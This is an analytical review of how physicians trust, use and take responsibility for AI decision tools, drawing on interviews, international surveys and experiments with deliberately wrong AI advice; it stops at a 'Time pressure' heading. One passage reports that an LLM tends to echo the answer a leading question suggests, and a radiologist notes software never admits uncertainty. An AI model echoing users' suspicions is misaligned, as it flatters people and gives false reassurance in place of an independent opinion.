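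The Charité physicians differed over when to look at the software's prediction. Some started from it and then checked it against the record. One of them found that it gave her a direction and saved her work. A large proportion chose to follow the two-step workflow, making their own assessment before consulting the prediction. One did so to keep an unbiased view, "because otherwise one becomes so lazy in thinking", though it took her extra work. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time may therefore be encouraging physicians to look at the prediction first, even though some consider it safer to start with their own assessment.

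The physicians distrusted the prediction less when it matched their own view. When it differed, most reconsidered, but some returned to their own assessment if they could not understand the difference. One went along with the tool when it agreed with her and "simply ignored it" when she found its answer completely absurd. If a physician treats every disagreement this way, the tool can never change her decision, so her reliance on it is zero by Guo and colleagues' measure, even if she likes having it.

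Agreement may still tell her something. Take a yes-or-no question that the physician and the tool each answer correctly 80% of the time, and assume that their errors are independent. Then

both right = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases

both wrong = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases

so they agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). She has good reason to feel more confident after agreement. In the other 32% of cases exactly one of them is right, and it is equally often the physician and the tool, so ignoring the tool costs her nothing on average unless she has some way of telling which of them is wrong.

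This depends on the errors being independent. One trainee pointed out that an LLM tends to give the answer that a leading question suggests, whether or not it is right. If the LLM always repeated the physician's suspicion, it would agree with her in 100% of cases, but she would still be right in only 80%. Nine of the 17 trainees mentioned that such tools can create a false sense of security. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should give the LLM the symptoms without her own diagnosis, as in Everett and colleagues' experiment.

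Physicians also disagreed about how many ideas a tool should offer. A Ghent physician thought it would be dangerous for the system to give information only about the illness she already suspected, and wanted it to "fight against tunnel vision". Some of the German trainees, however, complained that LLMs suggest more tests than a patient probably needs. A longer list is more likely to include a rare disease the patient has, but it also includes more diseases the patient doesn't have, each of which can lead to a blood test or a scan.

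The Liège physicians saw the most value in AI for "gray zones", where they are uncertain themselves, but trusted it least there. One radiologist complained that software "will never say that it doesn't know". A colleague's hesitation over a scan warns the radiologist to be careful, but she gets no such warning from software that always gives a definite answer, even in the uncertain cases where she most needs one.

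### What they want to keep

Almost all the Ghent physicians wanted to keep final responsibility, and Van Cauwenberge and colleagues sort their reasons into three kinds. Some physicians just wanted to stay in control, like the one who said, "I always want to do what I want." Others wanted to know what was going on, and would follow a recommendation if the system gave them enough information about it. A third group thought that physicians, as professionals, were entitled to the final choice. Developers could satisfy the second group by providing more information, but the other two groups' reasons do not depend on how well the recommendations are explained.

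However, the physicians asked for quite limited control. Many preferred a system that let them overrule its advice only if they gave a good reason. One said that pop-ups should make sure that behaviour had changed, and another thought that blocking some actions could protect people from themselves when "dealing with cowboys". The physician who always wanted to be free to choose objected to any blocking. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that feeling in charge mattered more to these physicians than actually having control.

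That falls short of what the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven call meaningful human control. As Van Cauwenberge and colleagues explain, their account has two conditions:

1. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation (tracking).
2. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and the moral significance of its effects (tracing).

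A physician with an override button may satisfy neither. The button helps only if she can tell when to use it. The transplant physician who saw a reassuring green score based on missing laboratory results could have overruled it at any time, but she had no reason to, and the program did not respond to the one fact that should have changed its output.

Most of the Ghent physicians also wanted to choose the treatment themselves, and one gave a good practical reason. This physician said that "many roads lead to Rome" but the AI shows only one, while the patient benefits from the road the physician knows best. If trials favour a new operation by a small margin, but the surgeon has performed the older one 400 times and the new one twice, the older operation may well be safer in her hands. A program that used only the trial results would recommend the new one. Adding the surgeon's own results would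 improve its recommendation, so the argument supports giving the program more information as much as it supports leaving the choice to the surgeon.

Many physicians also thought that AI could not deal with the differences between individual patients. A Liège urologist mentioned age, other illnesses and psychology, and said that these belong "to the human domain". A Charité physician had often seen experienced colleagues follow a gut instinct that turned out not to be wrong. Age and other illnesses are in the record, though, where an AI could use them, and memories of successful hunches are weak evidence, because people easily forget the hunches that failed. A radiology specialist in the English trust had a better argument. The AI there caught typical tumours but missed rare ones, probably because its training data included too few of them.

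Yet some physicians also want AI to help with rare diseases. A Ghent physician expected it to remind doctors of them, and some German trainees valued LLMs for the same purpose. This is compatible with physicians wanting to decide for themselves. An LLM may be useful for suggesting a disease that a family doctor sees once in a career, while the doctor decides whether it fits a patient whose history she knows. But an image-reading AI that was not trained on the disease may suggest nothing, and a physician who depends on it will then miss the disease too.

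Physicians agreed most on keeping the conversation with the patient for themselves. Eleven of the 17 trainees considered relationships, trust, empathy or knowledge of the patient's circumstances irreplaceable. A urologist in Liège gave the example of explaining to a man that he has cancer but that doctors won't treat it for now because it isn't dangerous. Charité physicians thought that giving patients bare figures would seem untrustworthy, and that they would have to explain a prediction in terms the patient could understand. One trainee disagreed with the majority and found some AI systems more empathetic than burnt-out doctors who can no longer listen.

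The conversation matters partly because the final decision may be the patient's. One Charité physician, who identified as a counsellor, said that the patient has final authority, since a treatment the patient has not chosen will probably fail. Several German trainees would not delegate decisions about values or a patient's existence to AI, which is close to Parsons and Rodman's position on the 85-year-old with cancer. But a radiation oncologist in Liège warned that patients can feel completely lost when they have to choose between two equally valid options. Such patients need someone to help them work out what they want, and most of the physicians saw this as part of their own job.

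Physicians wanted to keep making decisions partly because they need the practice, which would be true even if the tool were excellent. Eleven trainees feared that reliance on AI could weaken independent or critical thinking. A Liège radiologist doubted that colleagues who learn with the software know as much as those who learned without it, and expected them to struggle if it were taken away. Charité physicians had similar worries about younger colleagues. People tend to see this danger in those younger than themselves. Even some of the German trainees, whose median age was 34, thought that less experienced doctors were more easily influenced. Three of them admitted that an LLM had strongly influenced them or nearly done so.

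The need for practice is a reason for physicians to make some decisions without the tool, but it doesn't show how many. If the tool is better than they are, the patients they practise on get worse decisions. A trainee could get much of the benefit of practice by writing down her own diagnosis before looking at the tool's advice.

Finally, some physicians do not want the job that would be left. If software did everything, one in Ghent said, physicians "should just go home", and another imagined becoming a robot that presses buttons. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues compare this to a labour dispute and think the loss of a vocation should be taken seriously. They also observed that the physicians almost never appealed openly to fairness or patients' autonomy, but judged each proposal by whether it fitted their idea of what a physician does. This helps explain their resistance but does less to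 justify it. If, as the Tübingen ethicists argue, physicians have discretion because it serves patients, a hospital can consider their wish for satisfying work when it arranges that work, but the wish can't justify a worse diagnosis.

### Responsible for a tool they do not control

Most physicians in these studies hold themselves responsible for decisions they make with AI. The Charité physicians agreed that responsibility lies with the attending physician, and those in Liège consistently said that it ultimately stays with them. Among the German trainees, "the LLM said so" did not count as a justification for a clinical decision, and 11 of the 17 said that they could not delegate responsibility to the AI.

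The staff of the English trust were more divided. Twenty-eight of the 40 thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 must have said both. Only a few of the 40 were doctors. The figures are also rough. Nouis and colleagues list six doctors but quote a "Doctor 7" and a "Doctor 9", and some percentages elsewhere in the paper fit a group of 24 instead of 40.

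A physician can accept accountability for a decision and still think others share the blame. One doctor who signs the treatment orders asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" if the AI's advice is wrong. The signature makes the doctor accountable, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame or who is liable. Interviewers often ask who should be "responsible" without separating these meanings, so a physician who answers "I am" may be accepting only the duty to explain the decision.

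The Liège physicians expected to answer for errors although they do not control how the software is designed or how it works. A radiologist would have preferred developers to take responsibility but thought it unlikely. One German trainee could imagine truly shared responsibility only if a manufacturer stated how often its product was correct and accepted legal responsibility for it. A junior doctor in England feared that if an AI recommended an invasive test that turned out to be unnecessary, "patients might blame me, not the system". Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a liability sink.

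Hardly any physicians offered to give up the decision along with the responsibility. They accepted responsibility partly to keep the final say. Some at the Charité associated handing over responsibility with losing authority, and suspected that if physicians refused responsibility, nobody might be accountable for a decision made with AI. The patients interviewed in Liège also wanted a physician to be responsible. They forgave physicians' errors more readily than errors by AI, apparently because a physician is an identifiable person who can explain what happened.

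Dividing the blame requires knowing what went wrong. A developer asked whether the user or the algorithm is at fault when a system gives a patient the wrong priority. An administrator said that the hospital logs every AI recommendation and whether staff follow or override it, and investigates both the algorithm and the users if errors recur. But according to Nouis and colleagues, clinicians worried that these logs do not feed into the trust's serious incident investigations. If investigators see only the patient's chart, they will find a physician's signature and perhaps no record of the AI's advice.

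### What they want the tool to show

Physicians who expect to answer for a decision want to be able to explain it. Staff in the English trust used a program that flagged oddly shaped red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia but did not explain why. They had to investigate by hand and were unsure how far to trust the program. A senior doctor asked about such alerts, "how do I explain that to my patient?" Nouis and colleagues connect this to legal worries, since a physician may have to defend a treatment in a legal dispute when she chose it on advice she didn't understand.

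An explanation can help a physician defend a decision without helping the patient. If a program marks a harmless shadow on a scan as a tumour, the physician can later point to the mark to show why she ordered a biopsy. A warning that the program often mistakes this kind of shadow for a tumour could have helped her avoid the biopsy. Physicians who worry about legal disputes could therefore ask for reasons they can quote, when information about where the tool fails would help them more.

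The Charité physicians wanted evidence from clinical studies that the tool works and does not disadvantage particular groups, and an explanation of its output that they could pass on to patients. They did not demand to see every step of the calculation, which they knew is often impossible. Some also wanted links to the relevant research, or a way to choose which data go into the prediction. Choosing the data would give physicians more control, but they could also remove items until the prediction agreed with them. Interviewees in Singapore wanted access to trial data and treatment protocols, and one said that outside a trial it is much harder to understand what the CURATE.AI team is doing and why.

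The Liège physicians disagreed about what patients should see. Some thought that telling patients about AI was part of respecting their autonomy. Others feared it would only confuse them, especially if the software marked many harmless spots and the patient read about each one. One patient compared the software to a plumber's tools, which he doesn't ask about, while another wanted to know if AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

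### When advice changes how responsible a physician feels

The German trainees were sure that using an LLM leaves their responsibility unchanged, but seven of the 17 were concerned that AI support could make physicians feel less responsible or lead them to shift decisions onto the software. Trainees described the LLM as an outside perspective that can make a decision feel easier, and several thought this relief could be misleading because their professional duty stays the same.

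At the Charité, the same relief appeared as a benefit, because a prediction could further justify a decision and lighten the burden of responsibility. That may be good for a physician who lies awake over decisions she made carefully, but it is bad if the burden was what made her double-check the dose.

This matters for Parsons and Rodman's view that people decide better when they have a stake in the result. If they are right, patients benefit from a physician's awareness of her responsibility while she decides. An adviser that weakens this awareness could remove the benefit even if the rules still hold her formally responsible. The trainees' remarks do not establish that this happens, since most described a risk they could imagine, and a person may not notice a gradual change in herself. Researchers could look for it by giving physicians the same cases with and without advice and comparing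 how long they search the record and how often they go back to check.

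## Surveys of physicians on use, trust and liability

In 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. That figure is too high even by the AMA's own data, and much of the use it counts is for paperwork. Only 17% of the physicians said they used AI to help with diagnosis.

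### What the AMA counted

The AMA surveyed 1,081 physicians in August 2023, 1,183 in November 2024 and 1,692 in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the AMA asked physicians which of 17 uses of AI they currently incorporated into their practice. Of those who answered, 72% picked at least one, 19% picked none and 9% were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The 81% figure includes both the 72% who picked at least one use and the 9% who were uncertain.

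The AMA (2025) likewise reported that 66% of physicians used AI in 2024, which the 2026 report splits into 48% who named a use and 18% who were uncertain. The fairest series is therefore 38%, 48% and 72%, which is still nearly a doubling. These figures are not perfectly comparable, because physicians could not answer "uncertain" in 2023 and the list has since grown from 15 uses to 17.

| Share of US physicians (AMA) | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
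|---|---|---|---|
| At least one use of AI | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Uncertain what their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

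When the AMA asked physicians separately about clinical AI tools in 2024, 41% were not entirely sure whether they used any. A risk score in a patient's record may come from machine learning or from a simple formula, and it may look the same on the screen either way. A physician can therefore use advice from AI for years and truthfully report in a survey that she isn't aware of using any.

Using AI to summarize research falls between paperwork and advice. A physician might ask an LLM what the guidelines recommend for a pneumonia patient with failing kidneys, then prescribe what it suggests. She would probably tick "summaries of research and standards of care", even though the answer determined the treatment. Between 39% and 56% of physicians use AI for research summaries, diagnosis or both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The AMA did not ask whether they had a particular patient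 in mind.

As in the interviews, physicians also seem more eager to hand over notes than diagnosis. In 2024, 59% were enthusiastic about AI for documentation but only 35% about assistive diagnosis, even though 72% expected AI to help with diagnostic ability.

### The same question in other countries

A South Korean government institute surveyed 2,125 physicians online in October 2025. As 최 reports in *의료 AI 도입 ‘변곡점’ 선 대한민국…법적 책임 명문화가 관건*, 47.7% had used medical AI. Of these users, 68.0% had used it for diagnosis (about 32% of all respondents) and 33.4% for treatment (about 16%). Image reading was by far the most common application, reported by 83.3% of users. The AMA's list has no separate item for reading scans, so an American radiologist who uses software to detect bleeds must decide whether it counts as "assistive diagnosis".

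In March 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte Tohmatsu asked 561 Japanese physicians when they used AI to gather information. *日 의사 51%, 치료법 선택에 AI 활용...신뢰성 우려도 61%*, by 오, reports that 51% used it when choosing a treatment and 40% when making a diagnosis. Among those treating solid tumours, the figures were 59% and 46%. This supports the suspicion that much of the AI use American physicians report as looking things up informs their decisions about patients.

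Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе* describes an Anketolog.ru survey of 650 Russian doctors, in which 63% had used AI for diagnosis, treatment or prescribing in the past three months. About a third had used it to list possible diagnoses.

| Survey | What physicians reported | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (AMA) | Current use in their practice | 17% | not listed |
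| South Korea (최) | Having ever used medical AI for this | 32% | 16% |
| Japan (오) | Gathering information with AI for this | 40% | 51% |
| Russia (Sostav) | Use in the past three months | 63% for diagnosis, treatment or prescribing | |

The wording of the survey questions could account for much of the difference in AI use between these countries. A Korean physician who tried an image reader once in 2022 counts as a user, and so does a Russian doctor who asked a chatbot one question about a dose. The figures therefore don't show that Russian doctors depend on AI almost four times as much as American ones.

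### Evidence and protection

In 2024 the AMA asked physicians what would matter to them in adopting an AI tool. A channel for reporting problems came first, with 88% rating it important. Several conditions followed with nearly equal scores, including coverage under their usual malpractice insurance (83%), validation and monitoring of the tool by a trusted body (82%) and not being held liable for the AI's errors (82%).

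Physicians want evidence that AI tools work and protection from liability about equally, but one doesn't replace the other. If a bleed detector misses one bleed in 20, insuring the radiologist doesn't lower that rate or give her more reason to believe a negative result. Validation tells her how often the detector is wrong, but she may still have to answer for the bleed it misses. Protection could even lead her to rely on a detector she doesn't trust, because if she can't be sued as long as she follows it, she has a reason to follow it when she thinks it is wrong.

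Fewer physicians (58%) thought it important to understand the tool's inputs and outputs, which is surprising because many in the interviews wanted to be able to explain the advice. But when the AMA asked what information would be useful, 77% chose references and information that help explain how the AI reached its decisions. The Charité physicians made a similar distinction.

Physicians in the 2026 survey ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% of physicians putting them first. Their average rank was 3.0, where random ranking would give 4. Monitoring of tools after they go on sale averaged 3.4, more oversight of AI medical devices averaged 3.6, and rules on telling patients about AI came last at 4.8.

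In 2024, by contrast, 47% ranked more oversight of AI devices first. This difference is not good evidence that physicians have since become more worried about being sued, because the 2024 list had only five actions and none concerned liability. Liability was already a concern in 2023. HealthExec's *AMA takes physicians’ collective temperature on current, planned use of AI* reports that the leading conditions in that year's survey were freedom from liability for AI errors, malpractice cover and data privacy.

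The AMA did not ask physicians who should pay for AI errors. A law that made physicians pay for every error would be a "clear liability framework", but those who ranked such a framework first presumably wanted one more favorable to them.

The Korean institute did ask who should be responsible when something goes wrong. According to 조, in *의사 2명 중 1명은 '의료 AI' 사용 경험…"법적책임 모호" 우려*, 35.3% of physicians favoured shared responsibility, 26.9% the developer and 18.0% the physician alone. But in the interviews, most physicians said that responsibility stays with them. The findings are compatible if the interviewed physicians meant accountability and the Korean physicians meant liability. Physicians may also find it easier to assign responsibility to the developer in an online form than in front of an interviewer.

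Unclear liability was the Korean physicians' most common concern, both among those who had used medical AI (69.1%) and among those who hadn't (76.0%). The difference may be because experience reassures physicians a little, or because the most worried avoid the tools. When asked what would help most, 69.4% wanted clear rules on responsibility and compensation, and 59.6% wanted stricter approval standards.

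Elsewhere, more physicians worry about accuracy than about liability. In Russia, 58% named harm to a patient from an AI error as a main risk, and 39% named legal liability. Healthcare Dive reports that in a US survey by Doximity, a professional network for physicians, more than 70% cited accuracy and reliability as a top barrier and nearly half cited legal and regulatory uncertainty. The two worries are hard to separate, since a physician is most likely to be sued over AI advice when the advice was wrong and a patient was harmed.

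### Specialty and seniority

In the AMA's survey, 35% of physicians with less than 10 years in practice were concerned that AI would erode their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. The concern was also more common among primary care physicians (34%) than among medical specialists (25%) or surgeons (24%). The AMA did not publish these breakdowns for its questions on liability or validation, so its report does not show whether surgeons fear lawsuits over AI more than family doctors do.

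Physicians worry more about other people's skills than their own: 28% were concerned about themselves, 40% about their colleagues and 70% about current students and residents. Some of this difference is reasonable, because residents are still learning these skills. The gap between physicians' concern for themselves and for their colleagues is harder to defend, because those colleagues are also physicians who could answer the same survey.

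Axios' *Majority of doctors worry about AI driving clinical decisions, survey shows* (2023) describes a Medscape survey in which doctors aged 45 to 64 were more enthusiastic about AI's possibilities than younger doctors, though two in three physicians overall were concerned about AI driving diagnosis and treatment. Few of them could have had much experience with LLMs in 2023.

Use depends heavily on specialty. In Korea, 최 gives figures of 52.4% for radiology, 23.7% for cardiology and 10.7% for endocrinology. These are probably not the shares of doctors in each specialty who have tried medical AI, because the overall figure could hardly reach 47.7% if the highest specialty were at 52.4%. The order is still plausible. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of UK doctors, those in medicine and radiology were also more likely to report using AI, according to Healthcare Management's *Majority of doctors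 using AI are optimistic about its benefits*. Nearly 70% of the UK doctors said they had not had enough training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI.

Hospitals offer physicians little guidance on responsibility when using AI. Only 5.1% of the Korean physicians reported that their institution had guidelines on AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that only 22% of clinicians who knew of AI policies at their workplace said the policies set out which responsibilities belong to clinicians and which to the tools. Physicians who fear blame may not know what their employers expect of them.

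### What physicians think patients will accept

Patients' views of AI matter to physicians who worry about blame, and these physicians may be too pessimistic about them. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which most Americans were comfortable with AI input on their health care as long as humans oversaw it. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers underestimated how open patients are to AI making decisions about their care.

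Human oversight makes a big difference to whether people accept AI in their care. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment and 30% were comfortable. But 47% were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did a final review, and another 3% were open to AI doing it alone. Responses to Pew's general question support a provider's guess that most patients are uncomfortable with AI in their care, but Gallup's poll contradicts it.

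Patients who accept AI because a clinician can overrule it are relying on her to notice when it is wrong. Their comfort suggests that they trust her, and it may not last if they learn that she rarely overrules the AI.

### Who replied and who asked

The AMA's 2026 report gives no response rate. Physicians who find AI interesting are more likely to fill in a long form about it, and a large sample does not correct for this. Some participants also skipped questions or stopped early, so only 1,342 of the 1,692 answered the question about use. Among them, 72% used AI. The share for all participants would be 57% if none of the other 350 used AI and 78% if all of them did. Random sampling error adds only about two points either way.

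The Japanese health-screening society 日本人間ドック・予防医療学会 sent its survey, *2025 年 AI に関するアンケート* (2025), to 7,506 members and received 355 replies, a response rate of under 5%. Only 44% of respondents were physicians. About 27% of respondents said they had already introduced AI for reading images, but because most members did not reply, the true share among all members could in principle be anywhere from 1% to 97%.

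Most of the organisations that run these surveys have a stake in the results. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, as Bettelheim reports, so it benefits from a finding that physicians want liability rules. Doximity promotes AI as a practical tool for medicine, and its headline figure of 94% combines physicians who use AI with those who are only interested in it. In China, a study on the physician platform Gooddr found that 91% of 5,000 doctors had used AI tools or were familiar with them, according to City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI*, so that figure can include doctors who know about the tools but refuse to use them. This doesn't make the answers false, but it is a good reason to check what each survey asked before relying on its percentages.

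ASCII's *医師の9割がAIに期待、でも「誤診したら誰の責任？」* (2026) reports that 66% of Japanese physicians use AI and that their most common worry is responsibility for misdiagnosis, but it attributes this only to "a certain survey". It describes neither the sample nor the question wording, so the figure can't be used as evidence.

### Reported trust and actual reliance

Few of these surveys specify an AI tool, so physicians may have different tools in mind when they answer. One may say she trusts AI because she is thinking of the program that types her notes, and another may say he doesn't because a chatbot once invented a reference. Deloitte Tohmatsu did not ask the 561 physicians it surveyed which kind of AI they used, so a hospital can't use the results to judge whether its radiologists trust its software for detecting bleeds on scans.

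Clinicians who use AI do not necessarily trust it. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026) of 519 clinicians, about seven in 10 used AI at work, but most did not trust its output. They may still have good reasons to use it, such as improved workflow. Among surveyed Korean physicians who had used medical AI, 82.3% said it improved their workflow, but only 46.2% said it improved accuracy.

The Russian survey comes closest to measuring reliance. In it, 59% of the doctors said they had revised a decision at least once after consulting AI. But this figure doesn't show how often they did so or whether the changes helped patients. It would include the physician in the earlier example of 100 cases, whose changes of mind did almost as much harm as good.

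Half of the Russian doctors also said that roughly every third or fourth AI answer needs substantial correction. Doctors can report only the errors they notice, so even if they all answer honestly, a survey will miss most over-reliance, where doctors follow wrong advice without realising it.

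## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Experimenters can count how often physicians follow wrong advice because they plant the errors themselves. They usually give some physicians correct advice and others wrong advice or no advice on the same cases, then measure how much less accurate physicians are with the wrong advice.

The measured effect of wrong advice on accuracy depends on the comparison. Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of a set of cases correctly on their own, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 30 points lower than with correct advice, but only 15 points lower than with no advice. The other 15 points are the gain they would have had from correct advice, not harm from being misled. A hospital deciding whether to install a tool needs the comparison with no advice, because its physicians currently work without the tool.

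### Forty-four physicians and six cases

Qazi and colleagues, who published their trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested whether training protects physicians against wrong advice from an LLM. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the procedure:

1. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to phrase requests to them and how to judge their answers.
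2. They randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups.
3. Every physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the same six written cases, or about 12 minutes per case. A recommendation from GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, was available for each case. Physicians could consult it or ignore it, and could also use their ordinary reference sources.
4. One group got the recommendations as GPT-4o had produced them. For the other group, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.
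5. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored all the answers.

*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's public record, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Under the plan that Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered as *Trust or Verify?*, physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

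| | Sound advice | Errors in three cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The loss of 14 points is adjusted for chance differences between the two groups. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, one group may happen to be stronger. A statistical model can estimate the gap between evenly matched groups. For example, if the physicians who got the flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the others on identical advice, the raw gap of 11.6 points would understate their loss, which would be 14.0 points. Even the raw gap is larger than the 8 points the researchers designed the trial to detect. But the estimate of the adjusted loss is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval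 of 8.3 to 19.7 points in the preprint.

These averages also dilute the effect, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed cases. The same reasoning applied to the raw figures for the top diagnosis gives

(90.5% + *x*) / 2 = 76.1%, so *x* ≈ 62%

where *x* is the share of flawed cases in which they still chose the right diagnosis. Their over-reliance rate was therefore at most about 38%.

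Some physicians avoided the errors by never looking at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for physicians, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% did as well on the flawed cases as the group with sound advice did overall, those who consulted it were right only about half the time. This estimate is rough because the physicians who ignored the advice may have been better or worse diagnosticians than the rest. Still, it suggests that the 14-point loss understates how much reading a wrong recommendation reduces a physician's accuracy.

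The physicians lost 14 points when the AI gave wrong advice, even though all of them had taken 20 hours of training. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the training made the loss smaller.

### False information from any source

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that it shows the ordinary effect of false information, which would be much the same whatever the source. Suppose a physician reads a note that gives three convincing reasons why a patient's stomach pain comes from gallstones. If the patient is actually having a heart attack, the physician is more likely to miss it than if she had read nothing, whether the note came from ChatGPT, a senior colleague or a textbook.

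Physicians in the trial scored worse when they were offered wrong advice, but this does not prove that automation bias was the reason, or that they would have resisted the same advice from a person. Both groups were offered advice from ChatGPT, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the source from the effect of the errors.

Two more groups would decide the matter. They would get the same six cases and the same recommendations, word for word, but the researchers would tell them that an experienced colleague had written the text. One of these groups would see the errors and the other would not. Then

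extra loss due to AI = (score with sound AI advice − score with flawed AI advice) − (score with sound human advice − score with flawed human advice)

If flawed advice lowers performance by 14 points under either label, the AI label adds no loss, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If it lowers performance by 14 points under the AI label and 6 under the colleague's name, 8 of the 14 points come from the belief that an AI wrote it. A fifth group with no advice would show how much of the loss came from being misled and how much from missing good advice.

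An older experiment came close to this design. Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice and told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate under either label, which supports the objection. But the study had only eight cases, its participants were mostly less experienced physicians, and it predates ChatGPT. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that the fluent, confident language of LLMs makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Swapping the label on a text can't test it, because the text is equally fluent under both labels. Researchers would have to compare the LLM's wrong recommendation with a wrong one that a physician wrote in her own words.

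If physicians follow wrong advice because it comes from software, teaching them to distrust software might help. If any confident falsehood would mislead them equally, including one in a colleague's note, hospitals should put more effort into choosing tools that err less. Warnings about particular cases could help in either situation, and in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, such cues raised scores.

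The objection also leaves out how often physicians get advice from each source. A physician may ask a colleague about two patients a week, while software can advise her on all her patients and repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Even if wrong advice from an AI misleads her no more than wrong advice from a colleague, she may get far more advice from the AI.

### Sixty patients with a misleading label

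In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians never learned how the patients fared. In practice they often do, which might make a tool's errors obvious over time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this possibility in two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they were working doctors.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease, the fictitious Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time, and an AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect in either group in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness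 in each group from 0 to 100.

The right rating is the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the right rating was 50. In the second, 70% of each group recovered, so the right rating was 0.

| | First experiment, "high" | First experiment, "low" | Second experiment, "high" | Second experiment, "low" |
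|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Right rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The label would have harmed patients in the first experiment. On average, each physician withheld a useful drug from about 10 more patients in the "low" group than in the "high" group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five of the 30 "low" patients stayed ill because of their label. In the second experiment, the physicians gave a useless drug to most of the "high" patients and came to believe it worked.

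In both experiments, the ratings for "high" patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have rated how often treated patients got better without subtracting how often untreated ones did. People make this mistake without any AI, and Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality. But the mistake alone would have produced ratings of about 70 for the "low" patients too. Their ratings were about 20 points lower, although the two groups differed only in the label.

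Following the label also reduced the evidence against it. A physician who treated 27 of the 30 "high" patients saw only three go without the drug, too few to show what happens without treatment. Comparing the treated patients in the two groups was more useful, but she would typically see 19 of 27 "high" patients and 12 of 17 "low" patients recover, and chance could easily make one group look better. It is therefore a little harsh to blame an individual physician for not noticing that the label was wrong in the first experiment. But chance should favour each group equally often, so it can't explain why the average ratings differed. In the second experiment, the typical physician left 19 "low" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover anyway, which should have made her doubt the drug.

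After the first experiment, physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the neutral midpoint of 3, though its labels had been wrong throughout. Vinas and colleagues did not collect this rating in the second experiment. They had expected physicians who considered the AI reliable to follow its labels more closely, but found no sign that they did. General attitudes to AI didn't predict how closely physicians followed the labels either, so a questionnaire about trust would have done little to identify the physicians whom the labels misled.

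Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible in this situation. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions did not reveal whether anyone had tested the AI. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify deferring on the first few patients better than they justify the final ratings, which physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

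It is also uncertain how much the AI contributed to this pattern. In an earlier study by the same group, members of the public showed the same pattern when they saw similar labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to an AI. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that the source matters less than the false information, but doesn't confirm it, because the participants in the two studies differed in expertise as well as in what they knew about the labels.

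### Time pressure

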